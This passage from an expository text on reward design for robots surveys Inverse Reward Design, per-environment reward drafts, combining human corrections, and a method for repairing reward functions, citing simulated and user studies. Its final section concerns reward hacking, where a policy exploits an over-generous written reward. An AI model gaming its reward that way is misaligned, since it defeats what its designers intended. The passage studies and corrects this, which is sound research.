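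Their experiments used simulated grid maps. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the draft literally often drove through the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the draft used those numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The experiments had no human participants, and the researchers generated the drafts themselves.

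Caution can also stop useful action. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. The method also works only if the rewards it considers include the true reward or something close to it.

### One draft for each environment

If a draft is only evidence about the environment where the designer tested it, the designer can write a separate draft for each environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) combine such drafts by multiplying their likelihoods. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting weights.

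Suppose the designer writes a travel weight of 1 for the first town, where any weight from 0.75 to 1.125 works, and 2 for a second town, where any weight from 1 to 3 works. Averaging the drafts gives 1.5, which would leave the van at the depot in the first town. But every weight from 1 to 1.125 works in both towns, so the behaviour the designer wants is consistent even though the drafts look contradictory.

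Ratner and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, in which the designer looks for a single reward that works everywhere. In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for a robot crossing five grid maps with different kinds of terrain. In the second, 60 people set weights for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a household scene. The four weights were for the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

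Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took an average of 51.4% less time than writing a single reward. On new environments, the robot's shortfall in true reward from the best possible behaviour was 69.8% smaller. Participants found the method easier, and in the grid study their average rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49. The advantage in quality remained when the researchers also applied the inference from Inverse Reward Design to the single rewards, so it didn't come from the inference alone.

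In further grid studies, the method did best when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains per map, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one. The time saved was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

The task was easier than ordinary reward design because participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that produced it. Hospital staff designing a reward would first have to agree on how close a robot may pass to a patient.

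### Combining a draft with later corrections

Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal something about the reward. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stop rather than continue, and someone who pushes its arm aside has chosen the new path over other possible ones. Each choice adds a constraint on the weights, so a robot can combine different kinds of feedback.

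They illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficient movement against its distances from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 possible settings of the three weights. A draft reward that weights all three objectives equally produces the right paths in two training scenes. This rules out many settings, but some that remain produce bad paths in two new scenes.

The robot then shows a path that stays too close to the table, and the person replaces it with a more direct one. This rules out the settings that sacrifice too much efficiency to stay near the table. Finally, the person compares two paths and again chooses the more efficient one. All the remaining settings produce the right path in all four scenes.

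The case shows how the constraints combine, but it doesn't test how people behave, because the responses follow from true weights the researchers already knew. In separate simulations on grid maps, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations of the right behaviour were most informative at first, but comparisons became more useful once few possibilities remained.

### When no weights can fit

All these methods for finding weights fail if the reward lacks a necessary term. Suppose two tours earn the same prize, but the shorter one passes a hospital at night, and the dispatcher always prefers the longer one to avoid the noise. No positive weight on travel can explain this choice. A method that allows for mistakes may treat it as one and shift the other weights to fit it. Repeating the question helps to distinguish a mistake from a missing term, because a careless dispatcher will sometimes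 change the answer, while one who cares about noise will keep choosing the quiet tour. In the Lunar Lander study, the problem was avoided by assuming that the eight terms were sufficient.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + *g*

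The correction *g* is a neural network that takes the situation, the action and the next situation as inputs. It can therefore penalise driving past the hospital at night, but only if the data include the van's position and the time.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. Where the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the method favours leaving the reward unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because most known reward hacking comes from rewards that are too generous. These biases weaken over time, so the method can still correct other errors.

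Inverse Reward Design needs a draft reward that works well where the designer tested it, whereas this method can start from one that already produces bad behaviour. It learned good policies on the tasks that Pan and colleagues had designed to provoke reward hacking, and it needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward from scratch, though the comparisons were simulated. Each round requires training a new policy and observing its behaviour, so a hospital would need to run the early rounds in a simulator that reproduces the noise its patients hear.
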